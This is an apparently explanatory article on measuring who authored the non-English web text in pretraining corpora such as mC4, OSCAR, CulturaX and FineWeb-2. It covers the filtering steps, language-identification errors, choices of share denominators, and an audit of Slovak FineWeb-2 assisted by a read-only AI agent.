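# Auditing who wrote the non-English web text used to train language models

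## What web corpora are and what a provenance audit asks

A web corpus is a large collection of text that researchers have extracted from web pages for computers to process in bulk. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these collections as pretraining corpora, the text a model first learns from before being tuned to follow instructions. English also has large edited collections of books, news and scientific papers. Many other languages may lack them, which is why *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) builds its multilingual corpus from web pages alone.

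A provenance audit measures who supplied the text in a corpus. The result, called a provenance mix, is the share of the text that comes from each publisher or each kind of institution, such as churches, government offices, encyclopaedias, news companies and operators of spam sites. Corpus builders label documents by language but rarely by author, so an auditor has to infer the supplier from the web address, the text, or both.

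### How builders turn web pages into a corpus

Most open multilingual corpora start from Common Crawl. *A Monolingual Approach to Contextualized Word Embeddings for Mid-Resource Languages* (Ortiz Suárez, Romary and Sagot, 2020) describes it as a non-profit organisation with a free archive of web data. Crawling means running a program that follows links and saves each page it reaches and its address. Common Crawl publishes the results in batches, called crawls or snapshots. The November 2018 snapshot holds more than 20 terabytes of plain text.

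The details of the later steps differ from corpus to corpus. FineWeb-2 is a recent and well-documented example. To build it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*FineWeb2*, 2025) first dropped every address on a blocklist of adult sites, then ran a program that extracts the readable text from a page's code. The team set aside the English documents, about 40% of the total, for a separate corpus called FineWeb.

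The builders then identified each document's language with GlotLID, a classifier that assigns a language label and a confidence score. GlotLID covers 1,880 languages, so a page in any other language is either dropped or mislabelled. Because confidence scores are lower for some languages than for others, the builders set a separate cut-off for each language at the median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Cut-offs above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. The best cut-off for Swahili was around 0.3, and even that discarded almost 65% of the documents.

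Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. The usual method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words, here five words long, and estimates the share of sequences that two documents have in common. If A and B are the two sets of sequences, this share is the number in both divided by the number in either, |A∩B| / |A∪B|. Penedo and colleagues grouped similar documents into clusters, kept one document from each cluster and recorded the cluster's original size.

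The builders applied quality filters last. These were mechanical checks on surface features of a text: how often words repeated, how many lines ended in punctuation, and whether at least two very common words of the language appeared. For roughly a third of the languages, the builders also required words typical of that language, because text in a larger, related language had slipped in. They exempted pages whose URL contained the language's name or code from this requirement.

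None of these rules refers to an author, but they can change whose text stays in the corpus. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, trained small statistical models on Wikipedia and discarded the documents that looked least like it. This kind of rule favours publishers who write like an encyclopaedia.

### mC4, OSCAR, CulturaX and FineWeb-2

Researchers at Google built mC4 to train a multilingual model, and *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes both the model and the corpus. OSCAR began at Inria, the French computer science institute, and covers 166 languages by the project's own count. CulturaX merges mC4 with four OSCAR releases. FineWeb-2 comes from the company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL. Sizes below are in documents, terabytes (TB) or tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

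| Corpus | First released | Raw material | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 2020 | 71 crawls | 101 | 6.6 billion pages, 6.3 trillion tokens |
| OSCAR | 2019 | one crawl per release | 166 | about 11.5 TB (release 23.01) |
| CulturaX | 2023 | mC4 and four OSCAR releases | 167 | 7.2 billion documents, 6.3 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb-2 | 2024 | 96 crawls, 2013 to 2024 | 1,868 pairs of language and script | 5 billion documents, 20 TB, no English |

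The two totals of 6.3 trillion tokens are separate counts that happen to match. FineWeb-2 lists 1,868 language-script pairs, but only 203 of them have 10,000 documents or more, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

A corpus name can cover more than one version. The 2020 version of mC4 used 71 crawls, while TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists one made from 86. OSCAR changed more between versions. Its early releases sorted individual lines by language, which broke up any page that mixed languages. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues switched to labelling whole documents in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). The Alemannic German portion then shrank from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes, because Alemannic lines on mostly German pages now counted as German.

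To make CulturaX, Nguyen and colleagues relabelled the languages of the mC4 documents, then filtered and deduplicated the merged collection. These steps cut it from 13.5 billion documents to 7.2 billion. They skipped deduplication for almost half of the languages, those with 100,000 documents or fewer, to avoid shrinking their data further. In those languages, a text that ten sites have copied may still appear ten times.

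FineWeb-2 and CulturaX were in direct use in 2026. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) takes its training text from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) uses CulturaX to train small models in 18 languages. mC4 and OSCAR are still used at least indirectly, because CulturaX is built from them. The developers of the language model Salamandra also trained it partly on 20 crawls processed with OSCAR's software, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for mC4* marks the listing named "mc4" as deprecated but directs users to another listing, "allenai/c4".

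### Quality, publisher and originator

People who discuss training data often don't distinguish between whether a text is good, where it is hosted and who wrote it. For example, a health ministry might write a 500-word press release about a vaccination campaign and post it on its own website, and a commercial news site might then copy it in full.

The copy is fluent and in the right language, so every filter described above would probably let it through. Its publisher, the organisation responsible for the website, is the news company, but its originator, the organisation that first wrote the text, is the ministry. An audit that groups documents by registrable domain (the part of a web address that someone registers, such as example.org) will credit this document to commercial news. That correctly identifies the publisher, but anyone who takes it to identify the author will undercount the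 text written by the government.

Deduplication makes the problem worse because it groups the ministry's page and the news company's page into one cluster and keeps only one of them. If it keeps the news company's page, the corpus still contains the ministry's words but not its web address.

If an editor at the news site rewrites the first 60 words, each version contains 496 five-word sequences, and the two share 436 of them, so their similarity is 436 / 556, or 0.78. CulturaX treats documents as duplicates from 0.8 upwards, so both versions would normally stay, one under each publisher. FineWeb-2 uses MinHash with settings that match two documents with a probability that rises with their similarity s. The probability is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or about 88% here. If the editor had rewritten the first 125 words, it would fall to about 20%. A copied article can therefore remain as one document or two,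 depending on the corpus and on how much the editor rewrote.

Penedo and colleagues also propose repeating some of the surviving documents up to ten times during training, depending on the size of their original cluster. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters removed the most text from documents that had never been copied and documents that had been copied very often, so moderately copied text gets the most repetitions. A press release that a handful of news sites reprinted could fall into that range.

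"Where is it hosted?" is ambiguous because it can refer to the website or to the physical server. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) give the example of Egyptian recipes in Arabic that are on a French delivery network under a .com address. They tried to assign a country to web addresses and compared the result with the server's location and the country the page declared. None of these three measures identifies an author, and even among the labels the researchers were most confident in, all three agreed for only 9.1% of addresses and all three differed for 14.4%.

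### The first audits of English web text

These audits grew out of work on English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents from a single crawl and the forerunner of mC4. They argued that builders should document a web corpus at three levels: its metadata, the text it includes and the text the filters excluded.

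For the metadata, Dodge and colleagues counted tokens by website. The largest single source was patents.google.com, ahead of Wikipedia and every newspaper. They also used server location to estimate where a page's creators were. By that measure, 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages came from the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States despite its tens of millions of English speakers. They warned that many sites rent space in distant data centres, so a server's location may not match that of the people who wrote the page.

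A list of the websites in C4 is not enough to establish who wrote its text. Google's patent site uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in another language. Some applicants file their own translations, so this share is an upper limit on how many of the patents were machine-translated. For these patents, the publisher is Google, the originator is an applicant in Japan or elsewhere, and a machine may have produced the English wording.

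Dodge and colleagues also found that the sentiment of text about ethnic groups varies with its publisher. Across C4, the share of positive words among emotionally charged words was 7.5 percentage points higher near "Jewish" than near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. The researchers found a similar bias in a model trained on C4, but said explicitly that they had not shown that the text caused it.

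One study of excluded text examined a filter that deletes any document containing a word from a list of offensive terms. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Its designers intended it to improve quality, but it also changed whose writing remained in the corpus.

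Dodge and colleagues did not audit authors. They noted that web pages often lack the necessary information, and that guessing an individual writer's identity is both infeasible and ethically questionable. A provenance audit only has to identify the organisation behind a text, and organisations usually have a name, a website and a public role.

### What a language label leaves out

C4 covers one language. In a multilingual corpus, the label "Arabic" or "Spanish" covers text from dozens of countries and many kinds of institutions. Al Ghussin and colleagues argue that language alone is too coarse a unit for studying culture. A language label does not distinguish a state news agency in one country from an independent newspaper in another, or either of them from a shop. It also does not show whether a million documents come from a hundred thousand publishers or from five.

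How much an auditor can recover depends on what the builders kept. The OSCAR project's *OSCAR 2019* contains shuffled lines and no metadata, so a reader knows the language of each line but cannot trace it to a site. *OSCAR 23.01* keeps the header that Common Crawl stored with each page and adds rough categories such as "blog" and "news", which describe the kind of site but do not name its owner.

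A web address can sometimes show which country a page comes from. Al Ghussin and colleagues applied their method to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 and could assign a country to 25.6% of them. The remaining addresses contained no usable clue. Even a correct country label doesn't show whether a ministry, a church or a newspaper wrote the page. The text also may not be in the language on its label, a problem that Kreutzer and colleagues examined by hand in 2022.

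Authorship might matter more in a small language because one publisher can supply a large share of the text. Six hundred pages from one church are a negligible share of the three billion English pages in mC4, but they make up 60% of a corpus of 1,000 documents. Some corpora are even smaller. The Yoruba part of OSCAR 2019 has 8,906 words, about as many as a long magazine article, so a single website could have supplied all of it. Training methods can then magnify the imbalance. Xue and colleagues sampled text from each language in proportion to its number of pages raised to the power 0.3, so that small languages would be better represented. With 3,067 million English pages and about 1 million Swahili ones, each Swahili page was sampled roughly 270 times as often as each English page, including the pages of any publisher that dominated the Swahili text. A model may also carry over what it has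 learned from larger languages, which could dilute that publisher's influence. A lopsided mix of sources is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't by itself show what the model will say.

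## Choosing the corpus, the unit and the denominator

A provenance share is a fraction, and an auditor has to decide what goes into it before counting anything. For a publisher p, the share is

Σ (size × copies) over p's documents ÷ Σ (size × copies) over all documents in the denominator.

The size of a document is 1 if the auditor counts documents, or its length if the auditor counts words, bytes or tokens. The number of copies is how many times the document appears at the stage under study, such as the raw crawl or the text fed to a model. The denominator is the text against which the auditor measures p, for example everything in Swahili or only Swahili news. Two careful audits of one corpus can give very different shares for the same publisher if they make these choices differently.

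### Which corpora keep the web address

An auditor would ideally examine the text that a particular model was trained on, but developers often keep it private. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the training data of LLaMA and MPT were inaccessible although the models themselves were public. In such cases the auditor has to use an open corpus instead, and can group its documents by publisher only if the files include each document's web address.

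mC4 qualifies. Each record has an address, a text and a time stamp, according to Hugging Face's *mC4* card. The address can also survive further processing: a cleaned version of the Dutch portion, with 64 million documents, has the same three fields, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Clean Dutch mC4* shows.

The 2019 release of OSCAR is unsuitable because it has no metadata. Releases 22.01 and 23.01 include each document's web address in the crawl header. For 22.01, the OSCAR documentation recommends filtering on that field to extract Wikipedia documents, which is a small provenance audit.

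FineWeb-2 has more metadata. The Hugging Face card for a dataset derived from it lists each page's URL, crawl, date and duplicate cluster size, and the path of the archive file that holds the original page. An auditor can use that path to find the original page and look for a masthead or copyright line that text extraction removed.

HPLT, a series of corpora from a European academic consortium, combines Common Crawl with crawls from the Internet Archive. According to its card, version 1.2 includes each document's web address and the name of the collection it came from.

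| Corpus | Web address in the files | Useful to know |
|---|---|---|
| mC4 | yes (`url`) | also has a time stamp |
| OSCAR 2019 | no | lines are shuffled |
| OSCAR 21.09 | check a file | older file layout than 22.01 |
| OSCAR 22.01, 23.01 | yes (`warc-target-uri`) | full crawl header |
| FineWeb-2 | yes (`url`) | size of duplicate cluster, path to archived page |
| HPLT 1.2 | yes (`url`) | name of source collection |
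| CulturaX | check a file | builders used addresses to filter and deduplicate |
| CC100 | check a file | 2018 crawls only |
| MADLAD-400 | check a file | versions before and after final filtering |

Where the table has "check a file", the auditor should download the portion for one small language and look at its fields before planning an audit around it. The CulturaX team removed documents that shared a web address, so they had addresses when they did this. But OSCAR 2019 was one of the releases they merged, and an address column could have gaps for documents from that release. MADLAD-400, a Google DeepMind corpus of 419 languages, comes in document-level and sentence-level forms (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, *MADLAD-400*). An audit needs the document-level form, because a single sentence gives few clues to its publisher.

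### Documents, words, bytes or tokens

Suppose that three publishers supply all 10,000 documents in an invented corpus.

| Publisher | Documents | Average words per document | Share of documents | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 5,000 | 60 | 50% | 9% |
| Newspaper | 4,800 | 400 | 48% | 56% |
| Church | 200 | 6,000 | 2% | 35% |

The church supplies 2% of the documents but more than a third of the words. The shop supplies the most documents and the fewest words.

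A model learns by predicting tokens, so a publisher's share of tokens best approximates its share of the training. The share of documents is more useful for finding sites that produce many short pages. Reporting both shows whether a publisher is prominent because it has many pages or long ones.

The unit also affects comparisons between corpora. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens in four multilingual collections using the same tokenizer. In Spanish, MADLAD-400 had 57% as many documents as FineWeb-2 but 77% as many tokens.

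Words are hard to count in languages that don't put spaces between them, such as Japanese and Thai. In OSCAR 22.01, the French portion has about 9 bytes per word and the Japanese portion about 46. Japanese characters take up more bytes than French letters, but that probably explains only part of the gap. A program that counts words by looking for spaces will count more words in a Japanese page of short list items than in a Japanese page of continuous prose of the same length. Penedo and colleagues used separate word-splitting programs for different languages. When a language had none, they used the one for its closest relative.

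Measuring text in bytes distorts comparisons when a language has two scripts. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. A Serbian newspaper in Cyrillic would therefore count for almost twice as much as one that prints the same articles in Latin script.

Published file sizes can also be misleading. OSCAR's sizes for 22.01 include metadata, which makes little difference in English, at 8.5 bytes per word, but makes up most of the size of the smallest portions. The Aragonese portion takes up 10.6 kilobytes for 12 documents with 51 words in total, or more than 200 bytes per word. An auditor who wants sizes in bytes should measure the text itself, because the length field in the crawl header gives the length of the original document, according to the OSCAR documentation.

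Token counts depend on the tokenizer, which may split rare words and foreign names into many pieces. An auditor should name the tokenizer and, if the audit concerns a particular model, use that model's own.

### Before filtering, after filtering and in training

A publisher's share can change at every step between the crawl and the model. The builders of CulturaX removed 82% of the discarded documents for failing quality checks. For each measure, they generally removed the worst-scoring tenth of documents in a language. A publisher whose pages mostly fall in that tenth, such as a classified ads site, could lose nearly everything, while a newspaper loses little.

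In MADLAD-400, the final filters reduced the median number of documents per language from 27,000 to 1,700, but the median number of tokens only from 7.1 million to 1.2 million. Kudugunta and colleagues deleted, among other documents, those with fewer than five sentences, so publishers of short pages probably lost the most.

Deduplication can also change how much of a corpus comes from each source. Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 of the language datasets in HPLT 2.0, but in only seven of those in HPLT 3.0. HPLT 2.0 was deduplicated only within each crawl or collection, so an article that several crawls had saved could appear several times. HPLT 3.0 was deduplicated across all crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese. Oepen and colleagues attribute the fall in Wikipedia's share to this change, but they also used almost five times as much raw Common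 Crawl data, which may have contributed.

An auditor can measure the effect of filtering directly if the builders publish the text from before and after. Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb-2 in both forms, and the file listing in Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* includes a folder of removed documents, "acd_Latn_removed". Suppose the filters keep a fraction k of all documents in a language and a fraction kₚ of one publisher's documents. Then

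share after filtering = share before filtering × kₚ / k.

If a publisher has 10% of the pages before filtering, and the filters keep 90% of its pages but only 50% of all pages, its share rises to 18%. The filters account for 8 of those percentage points.

Those 10 points don't necessarily reflect the web as it is. The unfiltered version of FineWeb-2 has already been through language identification and deduplication, and either step could have favoured the publisher. HPLT 1.2 allows a finer comparison because it comes in full, deduplicated and cleaned forms. According to an HPLT announcement, HPLT 2.0 comes only in deduplicated and cleaned forms, at 21 and 15 terabytes.

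The text that a model sees in training can differ again from the files on disk, because a developer may repeat some of FineWeb-2's documents according to the size of their duplicate clusters. Penedo and colleagues call this rehydration. Their method starts from the share of documents that the filters removed at each cluster size, which they treat as a sign of quality. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, meaning that the model sees each of those documents ten times. Any cluster size with a removal rate above the overall rate gets a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between. If the interpolation is linear, the weight for a cluster size with removal rate f is

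1 + 9 × (g − f) / (g − m),

where g is the overall removal rate and m the lowest. With g at 40% and m at 20%, a cluster size with a removal rate of 30% would get a weight of 5.5.

Developers can choose other weights. Hugging Face's code page, *FineWeb 2*, suggests five repetitions for clusters of 5 to 99 documents, eight for clusters of 100 to 999, and one for anything larger. Another scheme, which Penedo and colleagues criticise for favouring the most heavily copied text, repeats documents with over 1,000 duplicates ten times. A text found on 2,000 web pages would therefore appear in the training data either once or ten times, depending on the scheme.

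These weights can greatly change a publisher's share. Suppose 5% of the documents on disk are press releases from clusters of 5 to 99 pages, all other documents are unique, and all documents are the same length. Under the weights on the code page, the press releases make up 25 / (25 + 95), or about 21%, of the training text. If the page that survived deduplication was on a news site, an audit by address attributes all five copies to that site.

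Repeating a whole language, by contrast, leaves each publisher's share of that language unchanged. When Xue and colleagues sampled small languages more heavily, they raised the weight of every document in a language by the same factor.

An auditor who wants to describe the web should use the earliest available stage of the corpus. A claim about a model requires the sampling weights that its developer used. If the developer has not published them, the auditor can calculate the share under several plausible weighting schemes and report the range.

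### All text or one genre

If news makes up 15% of all the text in a language, and a state news agency supplies 3% of all the text, then the agency supplies a fifth of the news. Its share of all text is better for judging how much of a model's training came from the agency. Its share of news may be more relevant to what the model learns about current events, although a model can also learn about them from encyclopaedias and blogs.

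To use news as the denominator, an auditor has to decide which documents are news. One way is to use a list of known news sites, which misses any site the compiler overlooked, and another is to use a classifier. Oepen and colleagues used a classifier to label documents in 104 languages by register, or kind of text, such as a news report or an encyclopaedia article. News reports tended to be the most common, but in the larger European languages persuasive text, especially descriptions written to sell something, was often at least as common. A news agency's share of all text could therefore be lower in one language than in another simply because the first has more online shops.

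The auditor also has to decide what to do with documents of unknown origin. Suppose the auditor identifies the kind of publisher for a quarter of the documents, and half of these come from governments. Governments then supply 50% of the identified documents, but their share of all documents could be anything from 12.5% to 87.5%. Quoting the 50% alone assumes that the unidentified documents resemble the identified ones, which is doubtful because government sites are often easy to recognise from their addresses.

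### What the crawl leaves out

Even "all text in the language" only means the text that a crawler reached and saved. Print, private messages and pages behind a login are mostly missing. So are publishers that block crawlers, since Common Crawl follows site owners' instructions. Common Crawl also cuts off files above a size limit, which was 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since, so a book on a single page may be incomplete. A newspaper founded in 2020 can't appear in CC100, which uses only crawls from 2018.

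Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) gives the coverage of 35 other languages in one 2025 crawl. Russian made up 6.1% of that crawl, Basque 0.03% and Maori 0.0014%. There was no figure for Cornish, Sardinian or Walloon because Common Crawl's language detector does not recognise them. A low figure can mean that few pages exist or that the crawler missed them, and the crawl alone cannot show which.

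Common Crawl is trying to find more of these pages through its Web Languages Project, introduced in December 2024. Speakers of a language submit the addresses of websites they know, and Common Crawl adds them to its seeds, the addresses where its crawler starts following links. By September 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions, adding over 4,700 addresses.

The project could improve coverage, but it also gives a few volunteers some influence over the mix of sources. If the only contributor for a small language submits mostly church websites, later crawls may have more church text even if the web itself has not changed. FineWeb-2 is unaffected because its last crawl dates from April 2024, six months before Common Crawl began collecting addresses from volunteers. An auditor who compares it with a newer corpus should check whether any publisher that seems to have grown was on the list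 of submitted sites.

An auditor can also compare two archives. HPLT 3.0 draws on both Common Crawl and 3.3 petabytes of Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020. If a publisher is prominent in one archive and almost absent from the other over the same years, the difference is probably due to how the crawlers chose their pages.

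## Checking that the text is in the language and written by people

Before grouping documents by publisher, an auditor should check that they are in the language on their label and that people wrote them. For example, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues found in *Quality at a Glance* (2021) that much of the mC4 text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, is in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda and Uganda. A table of publishers for the Shona portion would probably list many Rwandan websites as sources of Shona text.

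Mislabelled text also distorts the shares of publishers whose own text is correctly labelled. Suppose 30% of the documents in a corpus are in the wrong language, and a newspaper that publishes only in the right language supplies 10% of all documents. Its share of the documents in the right language is 10 / 70, or about 14%. An auditor can't correct the table by dividing every share by 0.7, because some publishers supply only mislabelled text and should be removed.

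Machine-generated text causes a different problem, because a page can be in the right language even though the person who wrote the original used another, as with the machine-translated patents in C4.

### How a small error rate swamps a small language

A language identifier might have to separate two related languages, one with 100 million documents on the web and the other with 50,000. Suppose it recognises 98% of the documents in the small language and mistakes only 0.1% of those in the large language for the small one. On a test set with 1,000 documents in each language, it would label 981 documents as the small language, 980 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of those labels that are right, would be 99.9%.

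On the web, the same identifier finds 49,000 documents in the small language and adds 100,000 from the large one. Precision falls to 33%. Penedo and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·e),

where x is the target language's share of the crawl, r is the share of its documents that the identifier recognises, and e is the share of all other documents that it wrongly gives that label. To reach a precision of 90% in the example, the identifier could mislabel no more than about 1 in 18,000 documents of the large language.

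When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-2, their language identifier labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and little presence on the web. Most of that text, an amount equal to a tenth of the finished corpus, was English and German. They had expected to catch such text by requiring common Dagbani words, but they had taken their word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied many articles from English without translating them, so the list contained English words. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the documents.

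Language identifiers also make errors when they have no label for a language and assign its text to another one. Kreutzer and colleagues give this as the reason mC4's Shona portion contains Kinyarwanda. The two languages can be unrelated. For example, much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 is in Twi, a language of Ghana.

Newer corpora still have such errors, but they are concentrated in a few languages. Oepen and colleagues asked fluent speakers of 23 languages to inspect random documents from HPLT 3.0, between 50 and 1,000 per language. For most languages, including Slovak, at most a few per cent of the documents were in the wrong language. For Asturian, the share was 19% to 31% (95% confidence interval), and these documents were often in Spanish. For Bosnian, the share was 66% to 75%, and most of these documents were in Serbian.

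Serbian text mislabeled as Bosnian is probably still useful for training a model to write Bosnian, because the two languages are mutually intelligible. In a provenance audit, though, the mislabeling is a serious error, because the table would show who publishes in Serbian instead of Bosnian.

### The audit of 205 corpora

Kreutzer and colleagues published the founding audit of this kind in 2022. They examined 205 single-language corpora from five public collections. Two of the collections, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other.

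The team recruited 51 volunteers with good knowledge of about 70 languages. For each corpus, one person labelled a random sample of 100 lines, or fewer if the corpus was smaller. A line could be anything from a single word to a short paragraph. The main labels were:

- correct, with separate codes for full sentences, short phrases and boilerplate such as menu text
- wrong language
- not language, such as product codes or broken characters
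- incorrect translation, for sentence pairs only

Volunteers also flagged pornographic and offensive text. They were told to be lenient, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality than to a best estimate.

| | OSCAR, languages equal | OSCAR, weighted by size | mC4, languages equal | mC4, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87.2% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 92.7% |
| Wrong language | 6.3% | 0.5% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
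| Not language | 6.5% | 0.8% | 11.4% | 5.0% |

The two averages differ because the big languages are much cleaner than the small ones. English alone makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR and 36% of those in mC4. For example, if one language has 91% of a collection's sentences, all of them correct, and nine others have 1% each, with half of each language's sentences correct, then the average is 95.5% correct when weighted by size but 55% when languages count equally. The size-weighted average mostly reflects the big languages, so it is almost no use to someone about to audit a small one.

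The equal-weight average of 72% is not an estimate for all the languages in mC4, because Kreutzer and colleagues chose the smallest languages in each collection and others for which they could find speakers. Results also varied widely between languages. No lines were correct in seven of the 51 OSCAR languages they checked, and fewer than half were correct in nine of the 48 mC4 languages.

A sample of 100 lines is enough to detect a severe problem but not to measure a small error rate. If 90 of 100 lines are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A provenance audit that counts documents should sample documents rather than lines, because a random line is more likely to come from a long document than a short one.

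The checker does not always need to speak the language. For a few OSCAR corpora, non-speakers with dictionaries and search engines chose the same label as speakers 98% of the time. For the sentence pairs in CCAligned, they agreed with speakers only 66% of the time, or 79% when the only choice was between correct and incorrect. The work took under two minutes for 100 lines of obvious cases and up to two hours for an unfamiliar language.

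Under the labelling scheme, a fluent advertisement for an online casino or a machine translation counts as correct, so a "correct" label does not show that a person wrote the text. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had no label for text that is in the right language but unnatural, and that they had not estimated how much of the text was machine-generated.

### Removing text in the wrong language

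Running a better language identifier over a corpus can raise the share of correct text, but it can also discard most of the correct text. When Kreutzer and colleagues tried this on the worst parts of CCAligned, the median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%.

Another remedy is to require each document to contain at least one word typical of its language, as FineWeb-2 does for about a third of its languages. Penedo and colleagues listed a word as typical of a language if more than 85% of its occurrences across all languages were in that language. They then measured each corpus's contamination, meaning the share of its documents that contained none of the listed words, and removed those documents only where contamination was above 10%.

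Native speakers labelled 2,000 random documents in each of three languages to test the filter.

| Language | In the language before filtering | In the language after filtering | Correct documents that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. For Gilaki, it removed most of the wrong text, but nearly three quarters of what remained was not Gilaki. It hardly helped for Moroccan Arabic, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to poor coverage of the language in the identifier's training data. The filter's word lists come from the same data, which is largely Bible text for many small languages.

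The filter also exempts pages whose web addresses indicate the language or country, which favours publishers who use such addresses and may change the provenance mix. For Nigerian Pidgin, the clues include "pidgin", "naija" and the country ending ".ng". A page from the BBC's Pidgin service was kept because its address contains "pidgin". A personal blog in Pidgin with a neutral address and none of the listed words would be removed.

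### An AI agent audits the Slovak part of FineWeb-2

The word-list filter wasn't applied to Slovak because Slovak fell below the 10% limit, even though it has a large and very similar neighbour in Czech. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (October 2026), Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan reported an audit of all 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb-2. They wanted checks that anyone could rerun on the next version of the corpus, which reading samples once doesn't provide.

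They used an AI agent to find problems. The agent was a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with tools to count documents by website or crawl, search the text, draw samples and run a language identifier on single sentences. It could not change anything. It could count documents without limit but read no more than 300. They told it to look for systematic defects, without naming any kind of defect or mentioning Czech.

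When the agent suspected a problem, it wrote a selector, a rule that picks out the affected documents. One selector picks every document with three or more matches on a list of profanities. The agent measured what share of the corpus the selector picked, read some of those documents and saved the selector with its evidence. Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different selectors.

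A native Slovak speaker then judged a sample of documents from each selector. The researchers mixed these with documents from other sources and hid the web addresses, so the speaker couldn't tell which selector had picked a document. A document counted as defective if it was not in Slovak, mixed Slovak with another language, or was junk.

| What the selector was meant to find | Share of documents | Judged defective |
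|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free web hosting | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam made of random words | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam stuffed with keywords | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Machine-translated content farm | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Network of adult spam sites | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |

In a random sample of the corpus, 2 of 25 documents were defective. Documents chosen by six of the seven selectors were defective far more often, so the labels support those six selectors. The three selectors for adult spam overlap, as do the two for Czech.

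The content farm, a group of sites that mass-produce pages, had 1,408,437 documents on 2,851 subdomains of firebaseapp.com and web.app. Its pages averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, and supplied 12.3% of all words. It was almost absent before 2022 but reached 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in 2023. These figures count everything on the two hosting domains. The annotator judged 74% of the sample defective, so defective pages probably make up about 4% of the corpus's documents (range roughly 2.7% to 4.7%).

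The farm passed FineWeb-2's filters because its text looks like good Slovak. The language identifier classified it as Slovak with high confidence, and its pages were not near-copies of one another. Even when Šuppa and colleagues applied stricter limits and required three more identifiers to label the text as Slovak, 86.6% of the farm's documents passed, compared with 52% of the rest of the corpus.

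The agent described the unsupported selector's pages as machine-translated, but the annotator only judged whether each page was in Slovak and whether it was junk. A fluent machine translation could pass both checks, so the labels show that the pages are mostly usable Slovak but not that a person wrote them. This matters for an audit of authorship because the pages are long and contain 3.2% of all words in the corpus.

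The researchers turned each selector into an executable test, which fails if the selected share of a later corpus rises more than 20% above the measured share. All seven tests run over the 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds. The researchers estimate that classifying every document with the language model would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. The tests need so little computation because they only read information that others had already computed for every document, such as its address and language score.

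Finding the problems did not require an agent. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model four fixed samples of 300 documents, without any tools, and asked it to propose selectors. One sample was random, and the other three held the documents with the lowest language scores, those on which the identifiers disagreed, and those with the most duplicates. The low-score sample led to four selectors that the annotator's labels supported, for $1.03. The three agent runs led to two, three and three such selectors, at more than twice the cost. Even the random sample was enough to reveal the content farm, since about 16 of every 300 documents come from it.

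The agent did give exact shares and describe each problem more fully. But once someone has a selector, a single database query can measure its share, as the researchers did for the selectors from the fixed samples. A team with little money could therefore start by reading low-score documents and a random sample.

The evidence comes from 255 documents labelled by one annotator, who clarified the definition of junk after the first 117 and later reviewed those labels and kept them. The tests catch known patterns, and nobody measured how much spam or Czech they miss. Two of the tests depend on language identifiers that are weak at telling Slovak from Czech. On 36 deliberately hard Slovak sentences, one common identifier was right only 22% of the time. Requiring three identifiers to agree on Czech gave 256 correct answers out of 257 on hard sentences with a single right answer, but it also labelled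 as Czech 28.5% of sentences that are valid in both languages.

### Machine-translated pages in small languages

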